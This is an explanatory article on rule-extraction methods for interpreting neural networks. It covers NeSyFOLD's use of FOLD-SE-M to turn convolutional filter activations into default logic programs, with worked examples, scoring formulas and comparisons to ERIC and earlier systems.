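# Extracting logical rules from trained neural networks as a way of interpreting them

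## What is rule extraction, and what must one know to follow it?

Rule extraction methods turn all or part of a trained neural network into logical rules that a person can read. The rules are meant to show why the network assigns an input to a particular class, which is hard to see from the network's many unlabeled numbers. Research began in the late 1980s with small networks and tabular data. In recent versions for image classifiers, the conditions in the rules are internal units of the network, and the rules form a short logic program.

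Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, illustrate the output of their system with this rule for photographs of rooms:

```
target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).
```

Under this rule, an image X belongs to the class "bathroom" if the bed unit is off, the bathtub unit is on, and exception number 1 does not apply. The sign `:-` means "if" and each comma means "and". The `ab` in `ab1` is short for "abnormal", and another rule in the same program defines when `ab1` holds. The learning algorithm produces the rule as `target(X,'2') :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X)`, where 3 and 54 are unit numbers and 2 is a class number. A separate labelling step then supplies the names "bed" and "bathtub".

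Actual output is less tidy. An earlier workshop paper, also titled *NeSyFOLD*, contains a program that Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2023) extracted from a network for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens. One of its nine rules is

```
target(X,'bathroom') :- not cabinet3(X), not countertop1_toilet1_sink1(X), bathtub1(X).
```

Eight of the program's thirteen units are named "cabinet", and the digits distinguish units that share a name. The long name belongs to a single unit for which the labelling step found three concepts.

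Such a program may explain the original network, meaning the trained classifier before any part of it was replaced or retrained. It may also make the final decision. Padalkar and colleagues use the program for both. They keep the layers that produce the features, drop everything after them and let the rules decide. The combination is the extracted model, which they call a "NeSy model" (short for neurosymbolic). An extracted model can be an accurate, readable classifier and still explain the original network poorly, so evidence that it classifies well does not automatically show that it explains the network well, or vice versa.

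### The units behind the conditions

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image classifier whose main components are filters, which some papers call kernels. A filter is a small grid of numbers that slides over the image. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the values beneath them and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, called the feature map, whose values are large where the local pattern matches the filter. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2023) compares a filter to a small magnifying glass for one kind of feature, such as an edge, a curve or a texture.

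That description fits the first layer best. Later filters take the feature maps of earlier filters as input, so they can respond to larger and more complex patterns. Bolei Zhou and colleagues reported in 2014 that some last-layer filters in networks trained to classify scenes behaved as object detectors. This finding prompted Padalkar and colleagues to name the filters in their rules after objects. NeSyFOLD takes its conditions from the last convolutional layer, which has 512 filters in VGG16, the network used in the NeSyFOLD experiments.

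A feature map is a grid of numbers, so it must be converted to a true-or-false value before a logical rule can use it. Padalkar and colleagues first reduce each map to one number, its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values). They then compare the norm with a threshold for that filter and write 1, for "on", if it is higher and 0, for "off", if it is not. This step, called binarisation, turns every image into a row of zeros and ones, one for each filter. A predicate such as `bathtub(X)` is true of an image when its filter has a 1 in that row. The row does not record how strongly a filter responded or where in the image it responded. Because the locations are lost, no rule over these predicates can express that a sink stands beside a toilet.

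Vision transformers process images differently. The network cuts the image into square patches, for example 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels for an image of 224 by 224, and turns each patch into a list of numbers, a token. In each layer the tokens exchange information through attention. Every token *i* has a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, all of them lists of numbers that the network computes from the token. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

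```
a(i,j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)
```

where *d* is the length of the keys and the sum runs over all tokens. Token *i* then receives the average of all the values, with these weights. As Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, put it for transformers in general, queries and keys determine where information comes from, and values determine what information arrives.

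One token, called CLS (short for "classification"), does not correspond to any patch. It collects information from the patches layer by layer into a summary of the whole image, and in the standard design the final classifier takes only its last state as input.

The attention weights of the CLS token are an unreliable guide to the objects in an image. *Teaching Matters* (2022), which compares vision transformers trained in different ways, reports that the attention maps of explicitly supervised models showed mainly sparse, repeating patterns. Traces of the salient objects were often faint, though models with larger patches gave somewhat more weight to regions containing objects. A vision transformer therefore has no equivalent of a CNN's last-layer filters that one could simply threshold, so NeSyViT, the extraction system for these networks, adds a layer to supply the rules' conditions.

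### Rules with exceptions

A logic program consists of facts and rules. Each rule has a head to the left of the `:-` and a body to the right. The basic meaning of a rule is that the head holds whenever the body holds (Rader and Russo, 2025, *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*).

The word `not` has a special meaning here. Under negation as failure, "not p" counts as true when the program offers no way to derive p, whether or not anyone has shown p to be false. This permits default rules, which hold unless a stated exception applies. The usual example is

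```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

If the only fact about Tweety is that Tweety is a bird, the program concludes that Tweety flies. Add the fact that Tweety is a penguin, and the conclusion disappears. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one. In general a default rule has the form

```
γ :- α1, ..., αn, not β1, ..., not βm.
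```

where the α's are the default part, the β's are the exceptions and γ is the conclusion.

For an image classifier, the facts are the units that are on. The condition `not bed(X)` is true when the norm for the bed filter does not exceed its threshold, which could happen even in a photograph with a bed half out of the frame. The condition describes a unit of the network, and it describes the room only as far as that unit reliably detects beds.

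Exceptions can have several conditions of their own. In the program for the three kinds of room, the first rule for kitchens requires that `cabinet1` be on and that none of three exceptions apply. The second exception is

```
ab2(X) :- not cabinet2(X), bed1(X).
```

Padalkar and colleagues paraphrase the kitchen rule, with its exceptions filled in, as describing a room with cabinets, without a bed and without the combination of countertop, toilet and sink. This paraphrase is easier to remember than the rule, but it omits a condition on which some classifications depend. In the program, the bed unit blocks the conclusion "kitchen" only if `cabinet2` is off, so the rule can still classify an image as a kitchen when both units are on.

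The programs are stratified answer set programs. An answer set is, roughly, a set of conclusions that the rules support and that does not invalidate the rules used to derive it. Programs with negation as failure may have several answer sets or none. The pair of rules `p :- not q` and `q :- not p` has two, one with p and one with q, while the single rule `p :- not p` has none. This happens because a predicate depends on itself through negation. Stratified programs avoid this because their predicates can be arranged in levels so that every negated predicate is below the head of its rule. The network's units form the lowest level, the exceptions come next and the classes are at the top. Working upwards through the levels gives exactly one answer set.

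That answer set could still contain two classes. If the units `bed1` and `countertop1_toilet1_sink1` are both on, one rule yields "bedroom" and another "bathroom". NeSyFOLD resolves such conflicts by arranging its rules in a decision list. The interpreter tries the rules from top to bottom and assigns the class given by the first one that succeeds.

### Accuracy, fidelity and rule-set size

Two of the three measures that recur in the experiments are accuracy and fidelity. Let *f* be the original network, *g* the extracted model and *y* the correct label of an image *x*. Accuracy is the share of test images for which g(x) = y. Fidelity is the share for which g(x) = f(x), whether or not the shared answer is correct. If the network mistakes a hotel room for a bedroom and the rules do the same, the image counts towards fidelity but not accuracy.

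The accuracies of *f* and *g* can differ by at most 1 minus the fidelity, because only images on which their answers differ contribute to the gap. In the experiment of Padalkar and colleagues with only bathrooms and bedrooms, the original network had an accuracy of 97%, the extracted model had 92%, and the fidelity was 93%. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. Replacing the last layers with rules therefore introduced errors on about 6% of the images and corrected errors on about 1%. This split is approximate because the published figures are rounded averages over five runs.

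Extracted rules can have high fidelity to a network, meaning that they give the same answers, even if they reach those answers for different reasons. For example, if bathtubs and tiles always appear together in the test images, a classifier that responds to bathtubs can agree with one that responds to tiles on every image.

Rule-set size is the total number of predicate occurrences in the bodies of all rules. The program for the three kinds of room has a size of 19, with 12 occurrences in the six rules for classes and 7 in the three rules for exceptions. Padalkar and colleagues use size to measure interpretability, citing experiments in which Isaac Lage and colleagues found that people had more difficulty with larger rule sets. Size is only a rough proxy, though. The bathroom rule with the bathtub contains the condition `not countertop1_toilet1_sink1(X)`, which adds one to the size but is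 redundant, because an earlier rule has already classified every image on which that unit is on. Size also doesn't measure whether a reader can tell eight kinds of "cabinet" apart. In *ERIC*, the paper on an earlier extraction system for CNNs, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) noted that there was no consensus on how to quantify explainability. They also described a common trade-off, in which turning continuous values into discrete ones makes the rules readable but loses information, which lowers fidelity.

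### From KBANN to deep networks

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a systematic review of 89 papers by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), dates the first method for extracting rules from a neural network to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, including a well-known system by Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik called KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks). KBANN began with rules that experts had written, such as rules about which DNA sequences mark the start of a gene. It built a network with one unit for each rule and set the weights so that a unit switched on when its rule's conditions held. Training on examples then adjusted the weights, and another algorithm translated the trained network into a corrected set of rules. These rules used the same vocabulary as the input, which was a list of symbols such as the nucleotide at each position.

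Many of the extracted rules had the M-of-N form, "if at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold". To find them, the algorithm grouped a unit's incoming weights by size and replaced the weights in each group with their average. Suppose a unit has three inputs, each either 0 or 1, each with a weight of 4, and a threshold of 6. One active input contributes 4 and leaves the unit off, while two contribute 8 and switch it on, so the unit computes "at least 2 of 3". d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, describe inserting knowledge, training and extracting as a neurosymbolic cycle. They also point out that when weights are set by hand, further training may erase the inserted knowledge. This is a good reason to extract the rules again after training.

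In 1995 Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle divided rule-extraction methods into decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic, a classification still in use. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit inside the network and combine them into rules for the whole. The algorithm that Towell and Shavlik applied to KBANN is decompositional. Pedagogical methods ignore the network's internal structure and look for rules that connect its inputs to its outputs. The best known is TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Shavlik published in 1996. It takes a trained network and a set of examples, queries the network on those examples and on artificial inputs where the examples run short, and produces a decision tree whose branches test the input features. Eclectic methods combine the decompositional and pedagogical approaches.

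Each approach has a drawback. A method like TREPAN works on any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs, but the tree it produces is evidence about the network's behaviour and gives no direct information about the computation behind it. Decompositional methods examine the computation, but this can require searching a very large number of possible rules. A unit with 20 binary inputs allows about 3.5 billion different conjunctions (3 to the power of 20), because each input can be required to be on, required to be off, or ignored. Grouping weights, as the M-of-N algorithm does, is one way to avoid checking them all.

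Interest in rule extraction declined after the 1990s and returned with deep learning. El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that most existing methods suit shallow networks, with one or a few hidden layers. DeepRED, from 2016, extended an older decompositional method to deeper networks. It uses decision trees to describe the units of each layer in terms of the layer before, then substitutes these descriptions into one another until only conditions on the inputs remain. The substitution can multiply the number of rules at every layer. ECLAIRE, from 2021, relates each hidden layer directly to the network's output and rewrites the conditions on hidden units as conditions on inputs, without chaining all the layers together. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on running networks on small devices, credits ECLAIRE with scaling better than earlier decompositional methods.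 DeepRED and ECLAIRE both take a trained feedforward network and its training data and return if-then rules about the input features.

Rules about input features are useful when the features have names. In a table of patients, a doctor already understands a condition on age or blood pressure. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and a reader learns almost nothing about bathrooms from a condition such as "the red value of the pixel in row 112, column 40 is above 0.6". The condition can also become false if the camera moves slightly, even though the bathtub is still in the picture.

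For images, the conditions had to come from the network's intermediate layers. Bologna and Fossati wrote rules in 2020 whose conditions were single neurons in the last convolutional layer, each tied to one position in one feature map. Townsend and colleagues used whole filters in ERIC, which gives far fewer conditions and makes them independent of position, and NeSyFOLD adopted the same choice. Townsend and colleagues call ERIC mostly decompositional and partly pedagogical, because it writes rules for the later layers and treats the earlier ones as a black box. The DNA rules of the 1990s used nucleotides, which already had names, but someone has to find out what a filter such as filter 54 responds to.

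### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Other researchers study the inside of networks without writing logic programs. Sawant and Krejčí review much of this work as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reconstruct the algorithm a network has learned.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of a frozen network to test whether the activations contain a given piece of information. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a layer, but not that the network uses it.

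Sparse autoencoders address the problem of polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations by combining a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers test a proposed circuit by replacing or removing a component's activations and checking whether the network's output changes as they predicted.

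## How does a table of zeros and ones become a logic program?

NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT both use FOLD-SE-M to write the rules. Huaduo Wang and Gopal Gupta designed this algorithm for ordinary tables such as census records and medical data. Its input has one row for each training image. The last column holds a class, and each of the other columns holds the binarised value, 0 or 1, of one unit of the network. The algorithm has no access to the images or the network.

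The task belongs to inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that searches for logical rules from which given examples follow. Wang and Gupta (2021), in *FOLD-R++*, define it as finding rules H that, together with given background rules B, imply every positive example and no negative one. Tables of network activations rarely permit a perfect solution, because two images of different classes can have identical rows, so the algorithm accepts some errors.

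FOLD-SE-M is the latest in a family of algorithms that began with FOLD, which Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017) introduced in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*. FOLD learns a default rule first and its exceptions afterwards. FOLD-R++ made the search much faster and allowed negated conditions in the default part of a rule. *FOLD-RM* (Wang, Shakerin and Gupta, 2022) extended it from two classes to many. *FOLD-SE* (Wang and Gupta, 2022) changed how the algorithm chooses conditions and added pruning, which made the programs much shorter. The final "M" marks the version of FOLD-SE that handles several classes.

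### Choosing a condition

A literal is a predicate or its negation. Each unit in the table gives two literals, such as `bed(X)` and `not bed(X)`, so a layer of 512 filters gives 1,024 candidate literals. To learn a rule for bedrooms, the algorithm treats bedroom images as positive examples and all other images as negative. It starts from a rule without conditions, which calls every image a bedroom, and adds one literal at a time.

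Each candidate literal sorts the images into those for which it holds and those for which it does not. The algorithm counts the positives and negatives for which it holds (tp and fp, true and false positives) and the positives and negatives for which it does not (fn and tn, false and true negatives). It then computes a score that Wang and Gupta call Magic Gini Impurity. They give this formula:

```
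GI(tp, fn, tn, fp) = tp·fp / (tp + fp)² + tn·fn / (tn + fn)²
```

The first term is the share of positives times the share of negatives among the images for which the literal holds. It is 0 if these images are all positive or all negative, and 1/4 if they are evenly mixed. The second term is the same product for the remaining images. A low value means the literal separates positives from negatives well.

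The scores in the paper's own numerical example do not follow from this formula, however. They are negative, the algorithm picks the highest, and all thirteen finite ones agree with a different expression:

```
MGI(tp, fn, tn, fp) = −( √(tp·fp) + √(tn·fn) ) / (tp + fn + tn + fp)
```

For example, with tp = 3, fn = 4, tn = 8 and fp = 0, the square-root expression gives −0.38, which matches the value in the paper, while the printed formula gives 0.22. The printed formula gives a group of two images the same weight as a group of two hundred, whereas the square-root expression weights each group by its size. In the paper's example, the two expressions select different literals. The code presumably uses the square-root version. Literals that are wrong more often than right score minus infinity, so the algorithm never adds them.

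Earlier members of the family used information gain, the standard measure for building decision trees. When Wang and Gupta replaced it with the new score in FOLD-R++ and changed nothing else, the average program over 18 datasets shrank from 17.5 rules and 38.9 predicate occurrences to 8.3 rules and 18.8 occurrences, while average accuracy stayed at 0.88. The same substitution made almost no difference in decision trees (636 nodes on average against 615). Wang and Gupta have no explanation for this and leave it to further study.

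The search is greedy, meaning that the algorithm takes the best literal at each step and never reconsiders it. The finished program may therefore not be the shortest or most accurate one possible.

### Exceptions, and the settings ratio and tail

Each new literal removes some negatives from the set of images that the rule covers, but it usually removes some positives too. At some point it is better to stop adding conditions and to list the remaining negatives as exceptions. The setting *ratio* fixes that point. It is the number of false positives that the algorithm tolerates for each true positive before it closes the default part of the rule:

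```
false positives ≤ ratio × true positives
```

The default value is 0.5. A rule that covers 100 bedrooms may therefore cover up to 50 other images when the algorithm starts adding exceptions.

To learn the exceptions, the algorithm swaps the positive and negative examples and runs again on only the images the rule covers. The wrongly covered images become the positives, and the correctly covered bedrooms become the negatives. The resulting rules define a new predicate, such as `ab1`, and the algorithm adds `not ab1(X)` to the original rule. If the exception also covers too much, another swap produces an exception to the exception. The rule about birds and penguins would need one if some species of penguin could fly.

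With a ratio of 0, the algorithm keeps adding conditions until the rule covers no negatives or no useful literal remains. Wang and Gupta ran FOLD-R++ on 32,561 census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They report that it took around ten minutes and generated hundreds of rules with a ratio of 0, but took about ten seconds and generated 13 rules with a ratio of 0.5.

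FOLD-SE's *tail* setting discards any rule that covers too few training examples, by default fewer than 0.5% of them. After learning each rule, the algorithm removes the examples it covers, so later rules are learned from what is left and tend to describe chance patterns in the training data. In one FOLD-R++ program for the census table, the first rule covered 3,428 test records and the second 1,999. Each of the other seven rules, six of which were exceptions, covered two or fewer. On the same task, FOLD-SE produced a program of only two rules with the same accuracy of 0.85. The rules classify unmarried people as earning $50,000 or less if their capital gain is at most $6,849, and married people as earning $50,000 or less if their capital gain is at most $5,013 and their education level is at most 12.

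The limit applies during training, to exceptions as well as to rules for classes. In a table of 10,000 images, the default tail is 50. If 40 photographs of bathrooms activate the network much as bedrooms do, an exception that describes exactly those 40 will be dropped, and the program will still classify them as bedrooms. A high tail setting shortens the program partly by leaving out rare cases, which may be the ones a reader most wants to know about.

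### A worked example with twelve images

Suppose that a network has only two units, and that twelve training images have the following values.

| Images | bed | bathtub | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | bedroom |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | bedroom |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | bathroom |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | bathroom |

A person would probably write "bedroom if the bed unit is on, unless the bathtub unit is on". The default, "bedroom if the bed unit is on", covers five bedrooms and two bathrooms. That is 0.4 false positives for each true positive, which is within a maximum ratio of 0.5. The exception then removes both bathrooms.

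FOLD-SE reaches the same classification differently. It compares `bed(X)`, with tp = 5, fn = 1, tn = 4 and fp = 2, to `not bathtub(X)`, with tp = 6, fn = 0, tn = 2 and fp = 4. The scores are −0.43 and −0.41, so FOLD-SE chooses `not bathtub(X)`. (The printed formula gives 0.36 and 0.24, where lower is better, and leads to the same choice.) `not bathtub(X)` scores better even though it is right about only eight of the twelve images and `bed(X)` is right about nine. This is because every image with the bathtub unit on is a bathroom, and the score favors a literal when one of its two groups contains only one class.

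The rule now covers six bedrooms and four bathrooms. Four is more than half of six, so the algorithm must add another literal. Among these ten images `bed(X)` holds for five bedrooms and no bathrooms. No negatives remain, so there is nothing to learn an exception from, and the rule is finished:

```
target(X,'bedroom') :- not bathtub(X), bed(X).
```

Seven images are left, six bathrooms and the bedroom whose bed unit is off. The algorithm now turns to bathrooms. The literal `not bed(X)` covers four of them and the leftover bedroom, or 0.25 false positives for each true positive. No exception can remove the bedroom, because its row is identical to the rows of the four bathrooms. One more rule takes care of the two bathrooms with both units on. If ties go to the bed unit, the rest of the program is

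```
target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X).
target(X,'bathroom') :- bed(X).
```

The program classifies eleven of the twelve training images correctly. It misclassifies the other, a bedroom, as a bathroom, and any rule over these two units that got that image right would misclassify four bathrooms.

An exception does appear if the proportions change. Take 13 bedrooms, of which 12 have the bed unit on and none has the bathtub unit on, and 12 bathrooms, of which two have both units on and ten have neither. Now `bed(X)` scores −0.32 and `not bathtub(X)` scores −0.46. The algorithm starts with `bed(X)`, which covers 12 bedrooms and two bathrooms, then swaps the sides and finds that `bathtub(X)` picks out the two bathrooms exactly:

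```
target(X,'bedroom') :- bed(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- bathtub(X).
```

With a tail of 3 this exception would disappear, because it covers only two images.

The two bedroom rules are logically equivalent, since both require the bed unit to be on and the bathtub unit to be off. Changing the ratio to 0.7 would also rearrange the twelve-image rule without changing its classifications. The algorithm would end the default part after `not bathtub(X)` and make `not bed(X)` the exception. Whether a condition ends up in the default or in an exception depends on the counts in the table and on the settings, so the word "abnormal" is not evidence that the network treats bedrooms with bathtubs as a special case.

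### Why the order of the rules matters

On its own, the last rule of the twelve-image program would classify any image with the bed unit on as a bathroom. The rule is harmless only because the interpreter tries it last, after earlier rules have classified every image with the bed unit on and the bathtub unit off as a bedroom.

This order follows from how Wang and colleagues handle multiple classes. In each round, the algorithm takes the most frequent class among the remaining examples, treats all other classes as negative, learns one rule, and removes the examples it covers. A class can therefore come up several times, with rules for other classes in between. An image that satisfies none of the rules receives no class.

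The documentation of the authors' code, *FOLD-RM* on GitHub, writes the order out in full for a program that assigns 178 wines to three classes. Three of its lines, rearranged here in the order in which the rules apply, are

```
label(X,'2') :- rule1(X).
label(X,'1') :- rule2(X), not rule1(X).
label(X,'3') :- rule3(X), not rule1(X), not rule2(X).
```

`rule1`, `rule2` and `rule3` stand for conditions on the wine's chemistry. The fifth and last rule contains four such negations. The final two rules assign class 2 to wines with more than 11.56% alcohol and to wines with 11.56% or less, so together they put every wine not covered by the earlier rules in class 2.

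A compact listing leaves these negations out, and rule-set size does not count them. A reader who wants to know exactly when the tenth rule applies must also understand the nine above it. The order can even change which conditions are visible. In the twelve-image table the two classes tie at six images each, and if the algorithm starts with bathrooms it produces

```
target(X,'bathroom') :- bathtub(X).
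target(X,'bedroom') :- bed(X).
target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X).
```

This program makes the same twelve predictions. The bedroom rule is shorter than before because the rule above it already covers images in which the bathtub unit is on.

### Justifying a single prediction

A logic program can supply a proof of each of its conclusions. FOLD-R++ and its successors produce programs that run on s(CASP), an answer set interpreter that Joaquín Arias and colleagues published in 2018. s(CASP) is goal-directed, which means it starts from a query and works backwards to the facts without first computing the whole answer set.

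In image 7, a photograph, the bed unit is on and the bathtub unit is off, so the program with the exception `ab1` has only one fact about it, `bed(7)`. To determine whether `target(7,'bedroom')` holds, s(CASP) finds the rule with that head and tries to prove both parts of its body, `bed(7)` and `not ab1(7)`. The first is a fact. To prove the second, s(CASP) must show that every rule for `ab1` fails. The only such rule needs `bathtub(7)`, which cannot be derived from the program. So `ab1(7)` fails, `not ab1(7)` succeeds, and s(CASP) concludes that image 7 is a bedroom. The justification is the tree formed by these steps, with the conclusion at the top.

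A user can attach an English template to each predicate. A copy of the FOLD-R++ documentation, Socket's *fold r pp*, shows the resulting justification for a Titanic passenger whom the program classifies as having died. The justification has only his fare, 7.8292, and his age, 34.5. The fact that he was not female appears further down, in a list of everything the interpreter established, along with the exceptions that did not apply. The short justification includes positive facts but omits conditions that hold because something is absent. This matters for image classifiers, whose rules contain many conditions like `not bed(X)`.

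The explanation tool built for these programs gives more complete explanations. It prints the rule and marks each literal as true, false or unnecessary to evaluate. For one wine in class 1, it reports that the flavanoid value of 3.0 exceeds the threshold of 2.03, that the exception does not apply because the proline value of 970 is above 678, and that the preceding rule does not apply because the colour intensity of 6.38 is above 3.4. When a two-class FOLD-R++ program gives a negative answer, the tool lists, for each rule, a condition that was not met.

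A justification of this kind is an exact account of what the program did with the row of zeros and ones. The proof starts from `bed(7)` as a given, so it does not include the reason the network switched that unit on.

### What the rules cannot express

The programs look like first-order logic, the kind of logic that can speak about objects and the relations between them. A first-order rule could say

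```
target(X,'bedroom') :- bed(B), lamp(L), in(B,X), in(L,X), beside(L,B).
```

A rule about a lamp beside a bed has separate variables for the image, the bed and the lamp, and a two-place predicate, `beside`, that relates the lamp to the bed. FOLD-SE-M never produces such a rule from a table of activations. Each row of the table is one image and each column is one property of that image, so every predicate that describes the image has a single variable, X, which stands for the same image throughout the rule. Deleting X therefore loses nothing, and "bedroom if bed and not bathtub" has the same content as `target(X,'bedroom') :- bed(X), not bathtub(X)`.

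The decision list is therefore propositional, meaning that its rules combine only fixed true-or-false properties. It assigns a class, or none, to each possible row. Two units allow four rows, and the twelve-image program assigns "bedroom" to the row with bed on and bathtub off, and "bathroom" to the other three. The program for three kinds of room in the previous section uses thirteen units, so it is equivalent to a lookup table with 8,192 entries.

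Such a program can express that a lamp unit and a bed unit are both on, but not that the lamp is beside the bed, that there are two beds, or that the bed is larger than the lamp. A rule could use an added "lamp beside bed" column, but another program would first have to work out its values from the image. The original FOLD accepted target predicates with several variables and separate background rules, such as the rule that every penguin is a bird. FOLD-SE requires the same information in a single table. Wang and colleagues also exclude function symbols, and they use only stratified programs so that a simple, fast interpreter is enough during training.

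Exceptions make a program more compact without extending what its rules can express. Suppose a rule has three exceptions, each with two conditions. An exception fails if either of its conditions fails, so there are eight ways to pick one failed condition from each exception. Without the `ab` predicates, expressing this rule could take up to eight separate rules.

### Comparison with other rule learners

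Wang and Gupta tested FOLD-SE on 19 public datasets against FOLD-R++ and RIPPER, a widely used rule learner that William Cohen published in 1995. The figures are averages over the datasets, each split into training and test data in ten different ways.

| Algorithm | Accuracy | Rules | Predicate occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPER | 0.81 | 23.6 | 82.8 |
| FOLD-R++ | 0.88 | 18.1 | 40.4 |
| FOLD-SE | 0.88 | 4.2 | 9.2 |

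The gap is widest on the largest table, 145,460 Australian weather records used to predict next-day rain. RIPPER produced 180 rules on average and reached an accuracy of 0.63. FOLD-R++ produced 48 and reached 0.79, and FOLD-SE produced 2.5 and reached 0.82.

On 18 of the datasets, FOLD-SE and decision trees had the same average accuracy, 0.88, but FOLD-SE's programs averaged 9.4 predicate occurrences and the trees averaged 649 nodes. On the census data, the counts were 5 and 4,065. These counts are comparable in that a predicate and a node each test one feature. However, pruning is one of the main features of FOLD-SE, and Wang and Gupta do not mention pruning the trees, which is the usual way to shrink them. Some of the difference in size probably comes from comparing a pruned model with an unpruned one.

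There were also large losses in accuracy on some datasets, despite the equal averages. On recordings of brain activity (EEG), the decision tree had an accuracy of 0.85, FOLD-R++ 0.72 and FOLD-SE 0.67, so the shorter program was clearly a worse classifier there.

Image classification usually involves more than two classes, so the most relevant results are those for FOLD-SE-M on eight datasets. It averaged 11.3 rules and 21.3 predicate occurrences, against 55.8 and 102.4 for FOLD-RM, with an accuracy of 0.94 against 0.95. XGBoost, a powerful method that combines many decision trees and is hard to read, averaged 0.98 on seven of the datasets, about two percentage points more than FOLD-SE-M's 0.96. On the eighth, a small dataset of 336 rows about proteins in the bacterium E. coli, XGBoost scored 0.54 and FOLD-SE-M 0.80, which lowers XGBoost's average across all eight to 0.93, just below FOLD-SE-M's.

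Wang and Gupta also claim that small changes in the training data hardly affect the rules. This would matter a great deal for explanation, because two quite different programs from nearly the same images could not both be the definitive account of a network. The census data support the claim, since all ten splits gave two rules with five predicate occurrences and only slightly different numerical thresholds. But on a table of 270 heart patients, the programs averaged 9.1 predicate occurrences with a standard deviation of 8.5, so some must have been several times longer than others.

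All these tests come from the algorithm's inventors. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025), by an outside team, uses FOLD-R++ rather than the newer versions, partly because of "accessibility constraints". The test tables also differ from a table of filter activations. Most have fewer than 40 columns, and the columns have names such as age or humidity. The closest in width to the 512 filters of VGG16 is a table of voice measurements for detecting Parkinson's disease, with 754 columns and 756 records. On that table, FOLD-SE reached an accuracy of 0.82 with 12.5 predicate occurrences, and the decision tree reached 0.81 with 35 nodes.

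## How does NeSyFOLD extract rules from a convolutional network?

NeSyFOLD gives FOLD-SE-M a table of activations from a trained convolutional network and replaces the network's last layers with the resulting rules. Padalkar and colleagues modelled this procedure on ERIC ("Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions"). They changed the threshold above which a filter counts as on, replaced ERIC's decision trees with FOLD-SE-M, and automated the naming of filters, which was manual in ERIC.

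### How ERIC works

ERIC takes a trained network and its training images. It computes the L1 norm of each feature map, which is the sum of the absolute values in the grid, and averages each filter's norms over all training images. This average is the filter's threshold, so a filter is on for an image when its norm is above the average.

ERIC then learns a decision tree with a method similar to C4.5, a standard algorithm. Each branching point tests whether one filter is on, and each leaf gives a class. The tree is trained on the classes that the network assigned to the training images, even where they were wrong, so training optimizes fidelity to the network directly and accuracy only indirectly. Every path from the root to a leaf becomes a rule. If two rules differ only in whether one filter is on, ERIC merges them and drops that filter.

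Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on photographs of desert roads, driveways, forest roads, highways and streets. There are ten ways to choose three of these five classes, and they trained a separate VGG16 network from scratch for each. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, ERIC produced 25 rules, of which the first is

```
LW ∧ ¬SG → street
```

LW and SG are codes for two filters, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The researchers looked at the ten images that activated each filter most strongly and named the filters "crowd" and "grass". The rule therefore classifies a place with a crowd and no grass as a street. This is false in general, but it works reasonably well when the only alternatives are deserts and forests. Another rule classifies an image as a desert road if it has grass and activates none of three tree filters. That rule misclassified a forest road with few trees and a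 grassy roadside, and the original network made the same mistake.

The best results on validation images came from the last of VGG16's thirteen convolutional layers, with trees up to five levels deep. In this setting, the ten networks averaged 87.9% accuracy on test images and the extracted programs 78.3%. The loss averaged about 10 percentage points but varied widely. It was 0.1 points for desert roads, forest roads and highways, and 21.3 points for driveways, forest roads and streets. The average loss was larger on the training images, about 17 points, with the networks right on 98% of them and the programs on 81%. The programs were almost as accurate on test images as on training images, so the rules evidently did not reproduce what the networks had memorised.

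### Rules for several layers

ERIC can also learn rules for a chain of layers. Starting from layer 11, for example, it learns rules that predict each filter of layer 12 from the filters of layer 11, each filter of layer 13 from those of layer 12, and the class from those of layer 13. When the program classifies a new image, it takes only the zeros and ones of layer 11 from the network and derives the rest from the rules. A filter counts as off if no rule switches it on.

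Such a chain would describe more of the computation than rules for one layer, but its errors would accumulate. Suppose a rule for streets depends on five filters of layer 13, and the rules for each filter give the correct value on 95% of images. If the errors are independent, all five values are correct on only 77% of images.

Townsend and colleagues began with layer 13 and added earlier layers one at a time, back to layer 8. As they added layers, accuracy fell and the program grew exponentially, although they had made the trees stop branching earlier to prevent this growth. Each of these layers has 512 filters, so adding one can require rules for hundreds more filters. The average loss of 10 points applies to layer 13 alone, and they acknowledge that chaining layers loses further information.

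Odense and Garcez (2020) ran into similar difficulties when they extracted rules layer by layer in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*. For internal layers, they often found no rules that were both accurate and reasonably simple. They concluded that it may be impossible to use rule extraction as a general way to explain a network's internal logic. The final softmax layer, which turns activations into a score for each class, was much easier to describe with rules. Rules that used as few as 3 of its 128 input units often reached over 99% accuracy.

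NeSyFOLD extracts rules for a single step, from the last convolutional layer to the class, rather than for a chain of steps. This step is still longer than the one Odense and Garcez found easy, because VGG16 has several layers between its last convolutional layer and the class scores.

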